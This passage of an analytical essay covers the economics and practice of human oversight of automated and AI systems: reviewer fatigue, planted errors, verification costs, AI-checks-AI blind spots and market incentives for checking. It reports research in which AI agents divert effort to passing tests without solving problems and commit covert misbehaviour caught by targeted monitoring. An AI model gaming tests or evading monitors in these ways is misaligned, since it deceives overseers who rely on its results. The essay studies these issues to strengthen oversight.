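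Giving people back some of the work has stronger support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator helps, which supports Bainbridge's advice and the rotation of underground coal crews. Merely swapping one watcher for another would not have prevented the pilots' misses, because their performance did not decline over time.

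*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotation too, along with planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors measure how well the reviewer is doing, which a record of approvals cannot, and they mean the reviewer sees errors more often. If alertness fades as fast as it seemed to in the programming experiment, an employer would have to plant them often.

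### Displays and workload

Better displays clearly help when the old ones hide the problem, as at Three Mile Island, or obscure it with needless alarms, as at Northparkes. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but showing operators what the system is doing can reduce those problems.

Showing human overseers more information does not always improve their oversight. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased answer from an AI model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. An explanation written by the system that made the mistake is not independent evidence. A screen can also distract people from what it describes, as it did for the mine driver who was looking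 at the display instead of the road.

Lower supervision ratios address competition for attention, the problem that research identifies most consistently. Northparkes' operators preferred supervising three loaders to four. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which AI agents produce work faster than people can review it and people come to approve it by reflex. It warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

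The time careful checking takes gives some idea of how much one person can check. In the programming experiment, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An eight-hour day without breaks allows about 44 tasks at the slower pace or 83 at the faster one. Part of the extra time went on repairing the defect after finding it, so slowing everyone down would not necessarily raise the success rate to match.

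Beyond some point, reducing the workload no longer improves oversight. Pilots with nothing to do but monitor still missed 18% of their callouts, and the officer on *NCL Salten* fell asleep with only one ship to watch.

Adding a second reviewer helps most with errors that are already easy to catch. If each reviewer has a 75% chance of catching an error, as participants did with the easiest hidden defect in the programming experiment, two working independently will catch it 94% of the time. With the hardest defect, which 8% of participants fixed, two would catch it only 15% of the time. Real pairs would probably do worse in both cases, because the second reviewer tends to be less careful when they know the first has already looked.

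*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. That would cost little in a hospital or a software firm. It is much harder to arrange for a crane operator whose employer counts moves per hour, or for a ship's officer who is both the lookout and responsible for arriving on time.

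## What cheaper AI does to the remaining roles

An hour of a reviewer's time costs about the same whether the AI under review is cheap or expensive. Cheaper AI therefore leaves a firm with less work for people to finish, but it hardly reduces the cost of having people check its work.

The hypothetical firm from earlier handles 1,000,000 cases a year, and each costs $1 to do by hand. Its total cost was originally lowest when it automated 90% of them. The table shows its total yearly cost if machines get cheaper and wages stay the same.

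| Share automated | Original prices | Machines 10 times cheaper | Machines 200 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | $200,000 | $110,000 | $100,500 |
| 99% | $310,000 | $40,000 | $11,500 |
| 100% | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | $7,500 |

The firm switches to automating 99% of cases once machines cost less than 45% of their original price. Full automation becomes cheapest only after machine prices have fallen more than 120-fold, because paying people to handle the last 10,000 cases costs $10,000 a year. If a worker costs $50,000 a year, the cases left to humans originally kept two people busy. After a tenfold fall in machine prices, they take one person one day a week.

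Checking all 990,000 automated cases at $0.20 each would cost $198,000, about five times as much as the rest of the operation. A firm that checked everything would now spend six times as much as a rival that checked nothing, up from 1.9 times at the original prices.

The price of the machine doesn't determine whether a check is worth making. Suppose the machine gets 1% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches 75% of the errors. A $0.20 check then pays for itself if an average error costs the firm more than about $27. If a better machine gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, that threshold rises to about $267. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the case for checking, while a lower machine price mainly makes the cost of checking more noticeable.

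### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely because they measure different things. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

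Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted models' list prices for quality and found that they fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall at all during 2026. New models accounted for the whole decline. Prices for models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. The table shows how long the invented firm would wait if each rate continued and applied to the whole cost of its machines.

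| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a 120-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to complete a task (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| Cheapest models at a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months | 25 to 36 months |
| Models on sale, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 40% | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |
| The same model throughout (Zhu) | 7% | 33 years | 68 years |

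A firm that can switch freely to the cheapest suitable model will benefit from the faster price declines, but one that needs a regulator's approval for each change may have to keep an old model, and its costs could fall much more slowly.

Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, but Zhu's data included too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate. The price also depends on how hard the task is. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they got bigger and did more reasoning before answering. A firm that needs the best available model for its hardest cases could pay more each year until cheaper models catch up.

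More recently, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the financial-software company Ramp showing that the effective price businesses paid for tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, fell 41% between March and September. Zhu's list prices could still have stayed flat for much of that time if businesses got discounts or moved to cheaper models.

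Some of this decline may not last, because suppliers can't sell below cost forever. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the decline to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that the cost of renting AI chips rose over the same period. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year, and those savings should remain when the price war ends.

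Even free computing might not lead the invented firm to automate more. Suppose half the cost of each machine is computing and the other half is engineers' pay. If computing were free, the firm would spend $150,000 in total with the 90% machine and $160,000 with the 99% one, so it would still choose the 90% machine. It would automate more only if engineering also got cheaper, which may happen as AI does more of that work.

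Robot hardware is also getting cheaper, though not tenfold a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid robot had fallen about 40% in a year, to between $30,000 and $150,000. The Chinese company Unitree offered its G1 humanoid from $16,000 that year and a smaller model, the R1, from $5,900 in 2025. An employer would still have to pay for installation, repairs and software that could do the job. Lower hardware prices also don't fix performance problems, such as Amazon's stowing robot dropping items.

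### Why screen jobs may go before lifting jobs

Mine controllers, yard crane operators and remote helpers for picking robots already get nearly all the information they need through screens and radio, and act by sending commands. Software that could do these jobs would need little new equipment on site, whereas replacing baggage loaders would take new machines at every airport. Employers may therefore find it cheaper to automate the jobs they created for supervision than the manual jobs they have not automated.

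Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar pattern in scientific research, with physical work probably advancing less than digital work by 2030. The forecast doesn't cover mines or ports, but they face a similar obstacle.

Cheaper AI would probably first increase the number of machines each person supervises. If software dealt with half of a mine controller's calls, a company might give each controller 50 trucks instead of 25. Roy Hill would then need two controllers at a time instead of four, which would save about $1.3 million a year based on the earlier figures. The remaining controllers would take the calls the software couldn't handle while keeping track of twice as many trucks.

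Cheaper computing does much less to reduce the cost of proving that a system is safe. An airline would need about three million flight hours without an accident to show, from experience alone and with 95% confidence, that a system causes fewer than one accident per million hours. At 4,500 hours a year each, 667 aircraft would take a year to fly that many. Simulation and design analysis can replace much of this flying, but engineers first have to show that the simulator behaves like the real aircraft. They may have to repeat some of the work after a major software change.

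Liability costs don't fall with computing prices either. If the invented firm pays $20,000 a year in compensation for errors, that is a tenth of its operating cost at the original prices and half after computing prices fall tenfold. Supervisory jobs with no legal protection, such as helping picking robots, are therefore likely to disappear before those of airline pilots and ships' masters, even if software could do both equally well.

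### When human checking stops paying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They write the cost of verification as:

cost of verification = w × t / S

Here w is the verifier's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, and S is the verifier's experience. An experienced verifier can often tell early that something is wrong. A firm pays for verification only if it costs less than B, the most the firm will spend on checking that task. If AI is cheaper than a worker but verification costs more than B, the firm has a reason to use the AI unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

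Suppose a verifier costs $60 an hour, it takes two hours to find out whether the AI's work is correct, and the firm will spend up to $40 on a check. If the verifier's experience level is 4, a check costs $30 and the firm pays for it. If the level falls to 2, a check costs $60 and the firm stops checking, even though the AI is no better than before.

Experience could fall in this way because junior workers acquire it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. In the simplest version of the model:

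yearly change in S = routine work + simulated practice − d × S

The last term is the experience that people lose each year as skills fade. If d is 10% and routine work adds 0.4 units a year, experience settles at 4. If AI does half of the routine work, experience falls towards 2, reaching 3 after about seven years. At that point a check costs $40 and the firm stops paying for it. Slightly more than 0.1 units of simulated practice a year would keep experience above 3. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an employer could save money immediately and lose its verifiers years later.

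Mines without truck drivers already face this problem. Airlines could avoid it when they lost the flight engineer's seat as a training post, because they could start new pilots as co-pilots. That solution won't work if airlines eliminate the co-pilot's seat too.

Verifiers may also help replace themselves, because each correction an expert makes to an AI system can become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse." The remote helpers who choose grips for picking robots are a good example.

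The theory has two main weaknesses. Catalini and colleagues don't measure how quickly experience fades or how much firms will pay for checks. They also count any check that a machine can measure reliably as execution instead of verification, so their conclusion that human verification stays scarce follows partly from their definition.

### Using AI to check AI

A firm that can't afford human reviewers might use a second AI system to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, in which case the second will miss the errors that most need catching.

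Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying an AI checker from another supplier may not do much to avoid shared errors.

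The invented firm illustrates the possible effect of shared blind spots. Its 99%-accurate machine gets 9,900 of 990,000 cases wrong. A second AI system scans each case for a fifth of a cent and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. It never flags errors in a blind spot it shares with the first machine, but it flags 90% of the other errors. People then check only the flagged cases, at the same price and success rate as before.

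| Way of checking | Yearly cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $0 | 9,900 |
| People check every case | $198,000 | About 2,500 |
| AI picks cases for people, no shared blind spots | About $5,700 | About 3,200 |
| AI picks cases for people, half the errors in shared blind spots | About $4,800 | About 6,600 |

AI checking is worth having even with the shared blind spots, since it removes a third of the errors for very little money. But the firm could misread the result, because shared blind spots lead to fewer flagged cases and a lower bill, just as a more accurate machine would. Having people check a random 5% of all cases would reveal the difference for another $9,900.

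Checks that don't rely on AI judgement avoid the problem of shared blind spots. A weighbridge at a port, for example, measures weight directly, so errors in the software that plans the loading don't affect its reading.

### Whether firms buy enough checking

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers whether competition leads firms to spend enough on verification. In its model, AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to work that only scores well, such as passing a software test without solving the customer's problem. Owners can make this less rewarding by paying for verification, such as hidden tests.

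Pinter finds that firms in an economy with only one sector can buy too much verification. When every firm verifies more, AI does more useful work, so firms want more employees and bid up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert capacity. Each owner takes wages as given, so they don't account for this effect. If failures hurt only the firm that owns the AI, owners buy slightly too much verification, and a small cut by all of them would leave people better off.

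Firms may buy too little checking if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, because each firm's checking then protects the others and no owner counts that benefit. On balance, firms buy too little only if this effect outweighs the effect on wages.

Pinter concludes that if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, output would stay about the same because better control would make up for the smaller capacity. There would also be less diversion and a lower risk of a common loss.

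The model uses no data from real firms. Pinter asked four AI models to suggest plausible values, which is a weak basis for judging how large these effects are. The wage effect also depends on labour being scarce, so it should matter less as AI takes over more of the work.

Still, the distinction between private and shared losses fits the cases well. Amazon pays for most of the damage when a robot drops a jar in its warehouse, so it has good reason to check as much as is worthwhile. When a ship hits an anchored tanker, much of the harm falls on other people, so owners of crewless ships are more likely than warehouse operators to spend too little on oversight.

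### Two expectations about human work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They compare this to industrialisation, when machines took over manual labour and people moved to operating and supervising them. They think market forces will drive much of the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. They also expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

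In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect human influence to shrink. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. People could lose influence through many separate decisions to use the cheaper option, without any AI system seizing power.

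The mines partly support both views. By the earlier estimates, Roy Hill replaced about 340 truck drivers with about 35 controllers and map builders. Nearly all the remaining human work of running the trucks is control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but about nine tenths of the jobs have gone. More mines or more flights could create more control jobs, but at one controller for every 25 trucks, output would have to grow many times over to replace the lost jobs.

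Market forces have preserved human control where the firm itself paid for mistakes. United gave up its automated baggage system in Denver partly because the system misdirected and damaged bags. Market forces have worked less well where failures are rare or hurt others. The watch alarms were off on both *Solong* and *NCL Salten*, although using them would have cost the ships' owners almost nothing.

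The cases also show that losing a human role isn't always bad for people. Flying became safer after the flight engineers left, and the mines appear to be safer without drivers. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with society as a whole, and we can't infer from a safer mine whether people in general keep their influence when few employers need them.

### Influence from being needed

Workers can influence an automated operation without overseeing any of it. A ship can't safely leave until lashers have secured its containers, even though lashers can't tell whether the terminal's software has made a mistake. East Coast dockworkers could keep their limits on automation because employers needed them to move cargo.

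Workers lose this kind of power when their employer can manage without them. Pilots' unions kept a third person in some cockpits for years, but airlines eventually bought aircraft with no seat for one. Automation can also concentrate this power among fewer workers. The 35 people who run Roy Hill's trucks could stop as much ore as 340 drivers could, as long as nobody else could take over their work.

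Essential workers can still lose a strike. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers helped keep aircraft flying. Operators in a remote centre might be easier to replace than lashers, because a substitute could work from another building or country.

Refusing to work is a poor substitute for oversight. A strike stops good and bad operations alike, and workers usually strike over pay or jobs, not software faults. They may also use their power to block a safer machine. But if workers who can stop an operation learn of a danger from someone else, they can force their employer to deal with it, and an employer that needs no workers doesn't face that pressure.

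### What could keep people in oversight

Crewing rules protect human roles most directly because they apply regardless of what a machine costs. Regulators can also restore a role, as the FAA did by again requiring a second pilot on some Citation jets. But a crewing rule can't guarantee that the person is paying attention. It also becomes harder to defend as automation gets cheaper. A country that requires larger crews could face pressure from foreign competition, as the United States did over the flight engineer.

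Liability makes a firm pay for more of the harm its machine causes, so the firm is willing to spend more on checks. If the invented firm pays only a third of the damage, the $0.20 check is worthwhile only when an average error does more than $80 of damage. Liability has less effect when victims can't trace the cause, when the firm is too small to pay, or when the nearest operator takes the blame, as Elish describes.

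Catalini and colleagues expect insurers to play a similar role. An insurer could charge less to a shipping company that limits the number of ships per master, or refuse to cover one that doesn't keep records of near misses. But insurers set prices from past losses, and new systems have few past losses to use. Insurers also rely on clients not all having accidents at once, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model could affect many clients on the same day. An insurer might also just raise its price, and a company might rather pay that than hire another supervisor.

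Labour contracts can protect jobs without protecting oversight. An agreement to add a worker for each partly automated crane, as on the East Coast docks, guarantees a job but does little to define what the worker can see or stop. Unions could bargain for a right to halt a machine without penalty, or for a limit on the number of cranes per operator. Employers might accept such terms more readily than a ban on automation, though the terms would last only while the union had the power to renew them.

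Cheaper tools for reviewers lower the cost of a good check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when checking the AI's work was easier or the stakes were higher. An explanation from the AI helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. A software reviewer, for example, gains more from a test that would fail if the program were wrong than from a written explanation of why it is right.

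Tools can also discourage reviewers from approving the AI's answers automatically, for instance by making them give their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that interruptions like this reduced overreliance where explanations had not. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so an employer that chose tools by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

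People can catch more misbehaviour in the same amount of time if they review only the suspicious cases. Jarmak describes a study by Kale and colleagues in which this approach detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour by AI agents than asking people to oversee everything, when the false-alarm rate was 1%. The study used a test environment, and false alarms could be a bigger problem in practice, since a 1% rate produces 10,000 alarms for every million harmless actions.

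Jarmak also argues that naming someone as the reviewer achieves little unless that person can reject the work, and recommends sending a real rejection through the system to see whether it stops anything. Few of the employers described earlier would find that expensive. The hypothetical firm saves $160,000 a year when machines become ten times cheaper. It could use about $15,000 of that to have AI flag suspicious cases and pay people to check those and a random 5% of the rest.
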